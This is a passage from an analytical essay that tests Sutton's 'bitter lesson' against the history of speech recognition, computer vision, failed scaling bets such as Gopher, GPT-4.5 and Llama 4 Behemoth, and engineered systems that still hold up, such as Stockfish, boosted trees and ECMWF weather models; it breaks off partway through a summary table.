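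This evidence is limited because the programme's rules favoured built-in knowledge. A designer can write a complete grammar for requests to a document database, but not for everything that people say. Erman and colleagues note that IBM was funding separate work with a different objective, where systems could rely much less on strict grammar and a narrow task. Harpy also made more errors outside the test conditions. On strings of spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it used one set of templates for all speakers, and from 7% to 11% over the telephone. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and was hard to extend to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, though he thought his team could overcome these problems.

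The statistical methods did win later. According to Spicer's (2021) history for the Computer History Museum, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had a dictation system by the mid-1980s, Tangora, that could recognize up to 20,000 words. A new round of US government funding began in 1984, with shared data and common tests. In 1987, Kai-Fu Lee, one of Reddy's students, built Sphinx-I, the first system to recognize continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Lee combined Dragon's hidden Markov models with Harpy's beam search and trained the model on recordings of many people, which solved Harpy's problem with new speakers. Its successor, Sphinx-II, also used hidden Markov models and had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. Sutton's story would be roughly right if he had set it 16 years later.

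Data mattered as much as computing power. The learning procedure for a hidden Markov model starts with rough probabilities, then repeatedly works out which paths would best explain the recordings and adjusts the probabilities to fit. With enough recordings, the model can capture variations in speech that nobody has written rules for. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a 2014 article that Reddy and Baker co-wrote, identifies the combination of statistical learning, computing infrastructure and massive training data as the most significant force behind the field's progress. Baker's own company took a more practical approach, aiming for the best system that would run in real time on the desktop computers of the day and relying on simplified algorithms that gave more accuracy for the computation they used.

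Deep learning took over after 2010, at first replacing only the part of the Markov systems that matches sounds to states. The 2014 article describes this as an advantage, because researchers could keep decades of earlier technology, including the states. It also describes researchers going back from specially processed sound features to plainer ones, such as spectrograms (pictures of how much energy a sound has at each pitch), and letting the network find useful patterns. According to Spicer, neural networks had an error rate of about 5% by 2017, roughly the human level. The long movement towards less hand-written knowledge is therefore real, even though each generation inherited a good deal from the last.

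The 2014 article also describes Harpy differently from Reddy's early account. It groups Dragon, Harpy and the Sphinx systems as "all based on a single, relatively simple modeling principle", and says each represented the levels of speech as hidden Markov processes. Only Hearsay appears on the non-Markov side. A reader who knew only this version would reasonably conclude, as Sutton did, that the Markov side had won in 1976.

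This grouping has a technical defence. Harpy took its single network from Dragon, along with the idea of delaying decisions until more of the sentence had come in. One can also describe a network without transition probabilities as a Markov model that treats every permitted step as equally good. But that description leaves out the statistics, which made the later systems improve with more data.

This may be an example of hindsight. By 2014, hidden Markov models had led the field for a quarter of a century, so Harpy's resemblance to them looked like its most important feature. In the 1970s, Reddy had pointed out that Harpy lacked a part of Dragon. Two documents aren't enough to tell whether he had come to remember the project differently, and the later article may differ only because it had to cover 40 years in a few pages. His early account isn't neutral either, since he was describing the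 success of his own project. In 2021, Spicer put Harpy in the earlier era of templates and knowledge-based AI, so not everyone has adopted the later account.

With the dates corrected, speech fits Sutton's four observations rather well. Built-in knowledge helped in the short term, the approach ran into limits, and a method that could learn from more data and computation overtook it. But anyone counting wins at the end of 1976 would have counted speech as a win for a hybrid, so the conclusion depends heavily on when someone looks.

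### Computer vision

Sutton gives computer vision only a few sentences. He writes of the early methods that "today all this is discarded", and says that modern neural networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. An invariance here means that a particular change to the input shouldn't change the answer, so a cat is still a cat if someone shifts the picture to the left.

The older systems already did some learning. A SIFT program picks out distinctive points in an image and records the directions in which brightness changes around each one, in a form that stays much the same if the picture is rotated or resized. A learning algorithm could then use these hand-designed descriptions to tell cats from dogs. A convolutional network learns the descriptions too. It starts with layers of random pattern detectors, and training compares its answers with the correct labels on a large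 set of images and adjusts every detector to reduce the mistakes. In 2012, a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, by a wide margin. Most of the field switched to convolutional networks within a few years, so Sutton is right about which approach won.

"Discarded" is too strong, though. Researchers usually find that the first layer of a trained network has learned to respond to edges and patches of colour. The early researchers were right that edges matter, but nobody had to write the edge detectors by hand or supply an inventory of solid shapes.

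By using convolution, the designer builds in two substantial assumptions, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The network therefore doesn't have to learn either from data. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, so a detector covering the whole picture would need 150,528 adjustable weights. A convolutional detector covering a patch of three by three pixels needs 27, and the network applies the same 27 everywhere in the picture.

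This is in tension with the advice at the end of Sutton's essay, where he includes simple ways to think about space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop trying to build in. Convolution is a simple way to think about space, and the assumption that shifting an object doesn't change it is a symmetry. Nielsen adds that people often trace these ideas to research on the visual cortex of mammals, which would make convolution an example of building in what we know about our own minds.

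Sutton could reply that the amount of built-in knowledge matters. Two assumptions about pictures are far fewer than the thousands of features in Deep Blue, and they work equally well for recognizing cats, tumours and road signs. Brooks is right that people choose the network and label the images. But people design every general method, so if such choices made a system a hybrid, no success could count for general methods. It is more reasonable to count vision as a success for general methods with a small amount of built-in knowledge.

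That small amount of image-specific design was still important when Sutton wrote. Nielsen mentions attempts to recognize images with much more generic networks that leave it out. He enjoyed them but thought they looked like stunts and fell well short of the best results, though he cautioned that he hadn't followed the latest research. Competitive networks without convolution came into wide use only after the essay appeared.

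## Scaling bets that failed

Sutton's essay includes no bet on computation that lost, but the history of AI contains several.

Hindsight can make almost any project look like a disappointment. This section therefore counts a project as a failed scaling bet if its backers said on record that more computation, data or size would bring success, they then greatly increased that input, and the result fell short of their expectations. A list of failures, like a list of successes, can't give a failure rate, but it can show how these bets go wrong and whether anyone could have told the bad ones from the good ones beforehand.

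### Computers built for logic

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project to build highly parallel computers for AI. Its planners hoped for machines that could hold a conversation, translate languages and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The machines were meant for logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for a chain of rules that answers a question. For example, given that Ann is Bob's mother, that Bob is Carl's father and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. With thousands of rules there are a great many possible chains, and a parallel machine can try many at once.

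In the United States, Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 simple processors working in parallel. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) groups it with the Japanese project as hardware suited to LISP and Prolog, the languages used for hand-written rules. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out, and the Japanese project ended in the 1990s without producing the computers its planners had described.

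Hooker gives an economic reason why specialized machines of that era rarely lasted. Ordinary chips were improving so quickly and predictably that the next generation could erase a specialized machine's advantage. The falling price of computation, which Sutton gives as the cause of his lesson, therefore also contributed to the failure of projects meant to supply more of it.

The Fifth Generation project is weak evidence against Sutton's claim. Trying out rules is a kind of search, but a faster search only reaches conclusions that the rules already imply. If none of the rules concern age, a computer a thousand times faster won't discover that grandparents are older than their grandchildren. The project was limited by its built-in knowledge, and someone applying Sutton's distinction in 1982 could have ruled it out without knowing how it would end. The Connection Machine is weaker evidence still,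 since companies go bankrupt for many reasons unrelated to whether their technology works.

### Neural networks before the GPU

Neural networks are a major example of a bet that failed and later succeeded. According to Hooker, most of the ideas behind them existed decades before the networks worked well. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error so that training can adjust it, appeared in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks date from 1982, and researchers first trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the field accepted deep networks as promising only about three decades after those ideas were in place.

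In the early 1980s, *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a series of essays by supporters of neural networks, argued from evidence about the brain that such networks would need massive parallelism. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications per example, all of which can be done at the same time. The general-purpose processors of the time did them more or less in sequence and fetched the numbers from memory through a single channel, which made training a network with many layers impractical.

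Engineers tried to supply the parallelism. Hooker mentions an analog neural network chip from 1991 and a later design called HipNet-1. Both were promising but short-lived, because every new version needed custom silicon and there was no consumer market to share the cost. AI researchers couldn't afford to develop the hardware they needed, but video game players paid for the development of graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the same simple arithmetic for huge numbers of pixels at once. In the 2000s, researchers realized that neural networks could use GPUs too.

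Anyone who wrote off neural networks in 1995 would have been wrong, which is the best evidence in this section for Sutton's "eventually". It should also make people cautious about calling any recent failure permanent. But a supporter in 1995 couldn't have known whether the wait would last five years or fifty, and hand-built systems were better in the meantime.

Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Computation gets cheaper fastest for the kinds of arithmetic that chip makers support, which complicates Sutton's account of a single commodity that gets cheaper for everyone. Chip makers now mainly support matrix multiplication, because neural networks have paying customers. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were meant to handle rotated objects better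 than convolution does. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion models, an alternative to today's standard language models, might be in a similar position.

When a method fails to improve with more computation, the fault may lie with the method or with the chips. But Hooker's hardware lottery can't explain everything. Neural networks did well on GPUs, which were originally designed for graphics. Large collections of labelled images also arrived late, so hardware was probably not the only thing holding the networks back. Hooker concedes that the theory is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips.

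### Large models that smaller ones beat

In 2012 Google trained a network with about a billion weights, using 16,000 processor cores and ten million unlabelled images. The network became famous for recognizing cats. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition the same year, had about 60 million weights and trained on two GPUs. A year later, another team did Google's task with a few GPUs (four, by Hooker's count).

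Google's team wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect objects without labels, and it could. The project therefore doesn't really meet the definition of a failed bet, though its comparison with AlexNet is often described as a defeat for brute force. AlexNet learned from about a million photographs that people had labelled, which was a different and easier way to learn. The comparison does show that the number of processors is a poor predictor of which approach will win.

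Chinchilla, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, is a more instructive case because the developers of its predecessors were following a published rule. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, training text and computation grow. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these formulas hold over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can use cheap models to predict how an expensive one will perform. An influential early scaling law implied that as computation grew, the size of the model should grow much faster than the amount of text.

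The computation needed for training is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The factor of six arises because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and in about four more operations when training corrects it. This gives the following approximate figures:

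| Model | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight | Computation (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 |

Models had tripled in size while the amount of training text stayed about the same. DeepMind's researchers repeated an earlier analysis with larger models and a more careful set-up. They found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so a hundred times more computation should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text. By that rule, GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were trained on far too little text for their size. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test the rule, outperformed all three on a wide range of tasks.

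Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG therefore count as failed bets on model size. Gopher is not a failed bet on computation, because Chinchilla used about as much computation but divided it differently between model size and training data. Megatron-Turing NLG is closer to one, because it used roughly one and a half times as much computation as Chinchilla and still performed worse. Chinchilla's better division of computation more than made up for the difference.

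Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that it has become common for small models to beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights (the number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights). Hooker thinks the bitter lesson can't explain such results.

Hooker's examples are weaker evidence against the bitter lesson than they look. They compare models by size, which Chinchilla showed is different from computation. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so Llama had 4% of the weights but used around a fifth of the computation. It also came out later, when more was known about training. Hooker's chart of large models includes only those that scored below the best small model. Like Sutton's list, it selects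 on the outcome, so it doesn't show what share of large models lose. The number of losers on the chart rises over time, but the number of models submitted presumably rises too.

Hooker took the argument further in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. According to a summary, the essay credits much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training computation, and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's error on text, not its performance at useful tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, supports the second point with a reanalysis of existing data that found predictable scaling on such tasks in only 39% of cases. Hooker has a commercial stake in the essay's conclusion, having since co-founded Adaption Labs, which TechCrunch describes as built on the idea that scaling language models has become inefficient.

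### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

The most discussed recent case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" in computation. The training run was too big for one cluster, so OpenAI spread it over several. The research organisation Epoch AI (2025) judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI probably meant the model to be GPT-5.

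GPT-4.5 was poorly received. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, an earlier model, and ten times as much for output text. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5.

Yet GPT-4.5's technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by tmychow, reached the same conclusion from benchmark scores. It estimated how scores rise with computation using eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes, which Meta had released within eight months, too short a time for training methods to improve much. It then compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, which had used a tenth as much computation,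 and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it.

Both reactions make sense because the trend is so shallow. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, halving a language model's error takes about a million times more computation. That is six tenfold increases, each of which cuts the error by only about 11%. A laboratory can get exactly the improvement it predicted and still have a product that few people will pay ten times more for.

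Meanwhile OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Training a language model has two stages: pre-training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, which shapes how it uses what it learned. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers worked out how to use far more post-training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques could achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. This is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's training run very likely used less computation.

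GPT-5 therefore succeeded with a cheaper training run, but that isn't evidence that a bigger one would have failed. Following the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. According to estimates in Transformer, that would have occupied at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs for months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI was also in a hurry. Epoch AI expected the drop in training computation to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5.

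Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used more than three times as much computation as GPT-4, and says it didn't clearly outperform the best rival models. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, reports that Meta still hadn't released it a year later. In April 2026, after spending billions of dollars on a new team, Meta released a different model, Muse Spark, which had strong benchmark scores. Outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from more computation and how much from better people. Williams suspects that Meta's remaining weakness is in post-training, the "subtle art" at which OpenAI and Anthropic excel.

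xAI's Grok 4 may belong here too. Transformer says that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the company had "kind of tried to brute force" a result.

### Runs that nobody reports

All of these failures became public, usually because a company had already announced the model, but abandoned runs normally stay private. If Meta hadn't previewed Behemoth in 2025, few people would know it existed. In March 2026 the press reported that Meta had delayed another model, code-named Avocado, because it trailed the latest rivals in internal tests. In *Meta Is Delaying Its 'Superintelligent' AI Model After Performance Issues*, Small (2026) also mentions planned spending of up to $135 billion for the year. That figure covers all of Meta's AI work, and Small doesn't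 say how much computation went into Avocado, so nobody can judge it as a scaling bet.

Most attempts are much smaller than these. According to media reports analyzed in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Companies run experiments partly to find out which ideas will work at a larger scale before they pay for a large run. The large runs the public hears about are therefore based on ideas that passed tests other ideas failed. The summary of *On the Slow Death of Scaling* adds that industry laboratories have largely stopped publishing, so the failed experiments stay inside the company.

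Even published papers can omit failures. In *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them*, Weng (2021) objects that researchers commonly train many networks from different random starting points, report only the luckiest, and leave out the resources used to train the rest. Weng is promoting a rival type of network and makes the charge very broadly, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose a network's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the typical run, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. If one group reports the best of five runs and another the best of 100, their results will differ by more than a point on average, even if their methods are identical.

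Meta did something similar with the Llama 4 models it did release. It tuned particular versions to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported their scores, and gave the public different versions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Williams.

Counting unreported runs can also reverse a comparison of how much computation two models used. Epoch AI counts only the final training run when it says GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably used more, since OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So a small model that beats a large one may have taken a great deal of computation to develop.

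It isn't clear which side the missing records would help. Abandoned attempts to build in knowledge also go unpublished, and the largest scaling failures may be easier to notice than those attempts or smaller scaling failures, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will usually try to sell it. Without the missing records, no one can say confidently how often scaling bets succeed. The successful scaling of language models is an important result, but the number of attempts behind it is unknown.

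### Scaling the right thing

Sutton can fairly reply to most of this that he never claimed every method improves with more spending, or that the largest model always wins. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, making a similar point: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

The reply that failed bets scaled the wrong thing works only if someone can say what the right thing is before the results come in. If the right thing is whatever turned out to scale, no failure could count against the lesson. Sutton's essay defines the right thing independently of results, as search and learning rather than built-in knowledge. By that definition, a defender can fairly set aside the Fifth Generation project, whose knowledge had to come from people writing rules. Neural networks in the 1980s meet the definition, and they succeeded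 after a long delay.

The definition helps much less with the language models. Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and Chinchilla all qualify, because they learned from text by essentially the same method. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 qualify too, and the post-training behind GPT-5's gains draws heavily on reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field. An executive who accepted the whole essay in 2023 would still not have known whether to spend the next $200 million on a larger model, more text or more post-training. A defender who now says that GPT-4.5 scaled the wrong thing is judging by the outcome.

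Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims that are easily confused. The weak claim is that a model's error falls with computation along a predictable curve, which experiments can refute. The strong claim is that new abilities will appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that nothing can refute the strong claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. GPT-4.5's results fit the weak claim, but the people it disappointed had been hoping for something like the strong one.

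Megatron-Turing NLG is harder to explain away because it used more computation than Chinchilla, which beat it within about six months. Both were learning systems, so the result counts against the popular belief that whoever uses the most computation wins, but not against Sutton's claim that learning beats hand-written knowledge.

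## Hand-engineered systems still in use

Besides failed scaling bets, Sutton's essay leaves out engineered systems that lasted. A list of these can be as biased as a list of successes, since anyone who looks for old methods still in use will find some. To limit this bias, this section considers only fields that had a well-established older method when Sutton wrote in 2019, where that method has competed with newer learned systems on the same tests and the results are public whichever side won.

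Chess engines, prediction from tabular data and weather forecasting meet these conditions. All three were already known as areas where older methods had held out, at least for a while, so they aren't a random sample and can't show how often engineered systems survive. They can show which parts of a system survived and sometimes why.

### Chess engines

Chess is one of Sutton's examples, and when his essay appeared, general methods seemed about to replace hand-engineered chess programs. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, winning 28 and losing none. Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works on the same principles. In February 2019, a month before the essay, Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) to Stockfish by one point in 100 games. Leela won the next final later that year.

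Seven years on, Stockfish is still the TCEC computer chess champion. It won its 12th season title in a row in April 2026, beating a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela was the runner-up in ten of the previous 11 seasons, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 each time.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which looks ahead move by move but skips any line that can't change the decision. Suppose it has found that a knight move keeps the game level, and then finds that a bishop move lets the opponent win the bishop for nothing. It can reject the bishop move without examining the opponent's other replies. This method would work equally well in draughts.

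Stockfish's developers have added other shortcuts that can go wrong. *General terms*, a glossary in the program's documentation, describes several:

- Null-move pruning supposes that a player passes instead of moving. If the position would still be so good for that player that the opponent would never have allowed it, the program stops looking there.
- Futility pruning skips quiet moves, such as those that capture nothing, when the position is already well below the best alternative, because quiet moves rarely improve a position by much.
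- Late move pruning skips the remaining quiet moves after the program has searched the few that looked most promising.

These rules rely on how chess games usually go. In some endgames, every available move makes a player's position worse and passing would be the best option, so null-move pruning can give the wrong answer.

Stockfish's search is only partly hand-engineered, because people propose the rules but automated testing determines which ones stay. Volunteers lend their computers to a system that plays each changed version of Stockfish against the old one, often over tens of thousands of games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. This process resembles the loop of variation, evaluation and selective retention that Sutton sees in both search and learning,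 except that people supply the variations.

The part of Stockfish that judges positions has changed much more. Until 2020 it was a formula built from chess concepts that experts had written down, much like Deep Blue's. In August of that year, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the developers added a small neural network, an idea they took from shogi programmers. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version without it, a gain of about 90 Elo points.

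The network had to be fast, because the program runs it millions of times a second. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes how the first version achieved this speed. For each side, the input was a list of 41,024 yes-or-no facts, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". Most moves change only two or three of these facts, so the program could update the first layer by adding and subtracting a few columns of numbers. That layer held 10.5 million weights, and the remaining layers about 17,500. Even so, the network slowed the search from about 100 million positions a second to about 50 million. Leela, with its much larger network, examined about 40,000 a second.

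Stockfish's developers trained its early networks to predict how the older, hand-written version judged millions of positions after searching ahead from them. The networks therefore learned from examples the chess knowledge that people had written as rules, just as AlphaGo had learned human knowledge of Go.

Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written formula, frozen, for another three years. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons for deleting it in the summer of 2023. They had hoped the old code would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it hadn't. It made up about a quarter of the program, and Stockfish used it only for positions that one side had nearly won, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by about two Elo points. By then the old formula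 was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki, as quoted in a Lichess forum post. A gap of that size corresponds to an expected score of about 19% for the weaker side.

The history up to this point fits Sutton's account, but chess knowledge has since returned in another form. The release notes for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, describe new inputs that encode which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns. People chose these features using their knowledge of chess, and training determines how much each one counts. Training now uses hundreds of billions of positions, all of which the developers rescored with a strong Leela network. Stockfish's evaluations therefore come partly from Leela, its main rival, which learned by playing against itself.

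Drew Breunig uses Stockfish as a counterexample to the bitter lesson in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*. He argues that its team trained a model hundreds of times smaller than Leela's and "crushed Leela overnight", and that Stockfish "remains unbeaten". In the TCEC finals, however, Stockfish's winning margin over Leela grew only from seven points in July 2020, before it had a network, to nine in October, after it had one. Leela also beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC's 2023 knockout cup and won two other TCEC events in 2024, as Monroe and colleagues note. Stockfish still relies on heavy computation, but uses it for search rather than for a large network. On the fastest hardware, it searches more than 500 million positions a second, several times as many as Deep Blue.

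Leela, meanwhile, now has more built-in structure. It used to rely on convolution, which assumes that nearby squares matter most to each other. That assumption works well for photographs but badly for a bishop, which can cross the board in one move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) makes this point and recommends the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer can relate any square to any other.

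A plain transformer has no built-in information about the layout of a chessboard, so Monroe and colleagues added some. Their design treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and uses a method suited to the way pieces move to adjust how strongly squares influence each other in a given position. It selects a move by its starting square and destination. The chess engine Leela gained more than 100 Elo points when this design replaced a convolutional network of about the same size. In a smaller experiment that changed only how the network represents the relations between squares, the chess-specific method was 83 Elo points stronger than a simple one. It could also match the simple method's strength with about 60% of the computation.

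This result partly supports Sutton, because convolution was a human assumption that had been holding Leela back. But its replacement combined a more general network with a better human assumption, and that combination beat the general network alone. The two strongest traditions in computer chess now both combine learning with human knowledge. Stockfish added learning to an engineered search, and Leela added chess geometry to a learned player. Nobody can measure exactly which is better with equal computation, because Leela runs mainly on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary ones.

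### Prediction from tables

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables. A common task is to predict one column from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay. For years the standard tools for this have been gradient-boosted decision trees, in programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM.

A decision tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to a row of data and outputs an answer. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a program that predicts house prices starts with the average, $300,000, for every house. It then builds a tree to predict the errors, which shows that houses over 150 square meters sell for $80,000 more than predicted. To avoid overcorrecting, the program adds only a tenth of that difference, raising its estimate for a large house to $308,000. It fits the next tree to the remaining errors and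 repeats the process for hundreds of trees.

Boosted trees are a general method by Sutton's definition, because nobody writes rules about houses into a program that uses them to predict house prices. People still contribute a little, often by adding columns by hand, such as the price per square meter of nearby sales. The method also assumes that useful questions concern one column at a time. This suits tables, where neighboring columns such as a person's age and postcode have much less in common than neighboring pixels. The long success of boosted trees therefore counts against the popular belief that large neural networks work best on every task, but it is weak evidence against Sutton.

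In a 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, boosted trees beat deep networks on tables of up to 50,000 rows. *TabR* (2023) responded with a network that looks up similar rows before making a prediction, and reported strong average results and clear gains over boosted trees on some datasets. A boosted model already combines many trees, so comparing it with a single neural network would be unfair. *TabR* therefore compared ensembles of networks with ensembles of boosted models.

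*TabArena* (2025) is a larger attempt at a fair contest, maintained as a public leaderboard. It uses hand-picked datasets because public collections often contain duplicate rows, wrong labels or a column that gives away the answer. It also fixes in advance which rows each model may learn from and which rows test it. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) used 51 of its datasets and lists the competitors as seven tree-based methods, five neural networks, two simple baselines and seven pretrained table models.

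Pretrained table models learn from many other tables. Given a new table, they use the rows with known answers to predict the missing answers without further training, much as a language model can continue a pattern after a few examples.

When *TabArena* launched in 2025, boosted trees were still strong contenders. Neural networks matched them when researchers allowed more computing time and combined several versions of each network. Pretrained models excelled on the smaller datasets. Combining different kinds of model gave the best results.

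The effect of computing time fits Sutton's mechanism well. There is still good reason to use boosted trees when computing time is limited, but the case for them weakens as it increases. The success of pretrained models on small tables is more surprising, because a small table gives a network little to learn from and boosted trees had looked safest there. Pretrained models get around this by doing most of their learning on other tables.

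Boosted trees have probably lost more ground since the launch, as two of the seven pretrained models on the 2026 list date from that year. Grinsztajn, whose 2022 benchmark showed trees ahead, led the work on one of those two.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting relies on far more built-in knowledge than table prediction. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the wind, temperature and pressure in each cell will change over a short interval, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Individual clouds are too small for the grid, so scientists write approximations for their effects.

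The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the IFS, one of the leading physics models. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of South Asian monsoon forecasts, describes the versions that ECMWF used in 2022. The main forecast had a grid spacing of 9 kilometers and reached ten days ahead. A set of 50 forecasts, which gave a range of possible outcomes, had a spacing of 18 kilometers and reached 15 days.

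ECMWF also has a learned model, AIFS, a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. To forecast three days ahead, it makes 12 predictions in a row, using each one as the starting point for the next. The model does not have the equations of motion built in. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF put it into regular service on 25 February 2025. Staff support it around the clock alongside the IFS, and its forecasts come out earlier because it runs quickly.

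AIFS still depends on physics models for its training data. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in the record of past weather. Scientists fill them with a reanalysis, in which they run a physics model over past decades and keep correcting it toward the observations. ECMWF trained AIFS mainly on a reanalysis called ERA5, using data from 1979 onward. It then trained AIFS further on its operational analyses, which are estimates of the full state of the atmosphere that its physics-based system produces to start its forecasts. AIFS also needs a starting analysis every day, and the extra training adapts it to the ones ECMWF produces.

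AIFS has no physics built into its network, but it learned from data produced partly by a physics-based weather model. In this way it is more like the version of AlphaGo that learned from human games than AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules.

The reanalysis also limits the data available to train a learned model. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes versions that predict the atmosphere and the ocean surface together. Their training had to leave out 14 years of atmospheric data because the matching ocean reanalysis begins only in 1993, but this made a negligible difference to the forecasts. The final stage of training used only 2016 to 2022, partly because observations in those years are better and denser. The quality of the record seems to matter more here than its length.

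The learned forecasts still depend on the physics model they compete with. A defender of Sutton can say that a reanalysis is just a convenient way to store observations, and that a future network could learn from the raw measurements. That may well happen, and ECMWF's researchers already name climate reanalysis as a possible use for AIFS.

Researchers have also combined the two systems. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), the IFS calculates the forecast while a version of AIFS repeatedly nudges it toward the AIFS prediction. The nudging affects only patterns more than about 1,900 kilometers across, such as the large waves in the jet stream, and the physics model works out the smaller details. Since the learned model handles only broad patterns, it can use a coarse grid of about 120 kilometers, compared with 28 for the AIFS in daily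 use. It needs less computation overall, even though it covers 137 levels of the atmosphere instead of 13.

The design makes sense only if the learned model predicts the broad patterns better and the physics model still adds something at smaller scales. In Sutton's favor, the researchers also found that widening the network by half, from 1,024 to 1,536 numbers for each location, substantially improved its forecasts.

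### Why engineered parts last

The table sorts the engineered parts by their status in 2025–26. "Partly displaced" means that a learned system does the same job and performs better in some conditions, and "unchallenged" means that no learned system does the job in daily use.

| Engineered part | Learned rival | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's hand-written evaluation | Small neural network | Displaced in 2023 |
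| Stockfish's search rules | Leela's search, which a large network guides | Hybrid, working with a learned evaluator |
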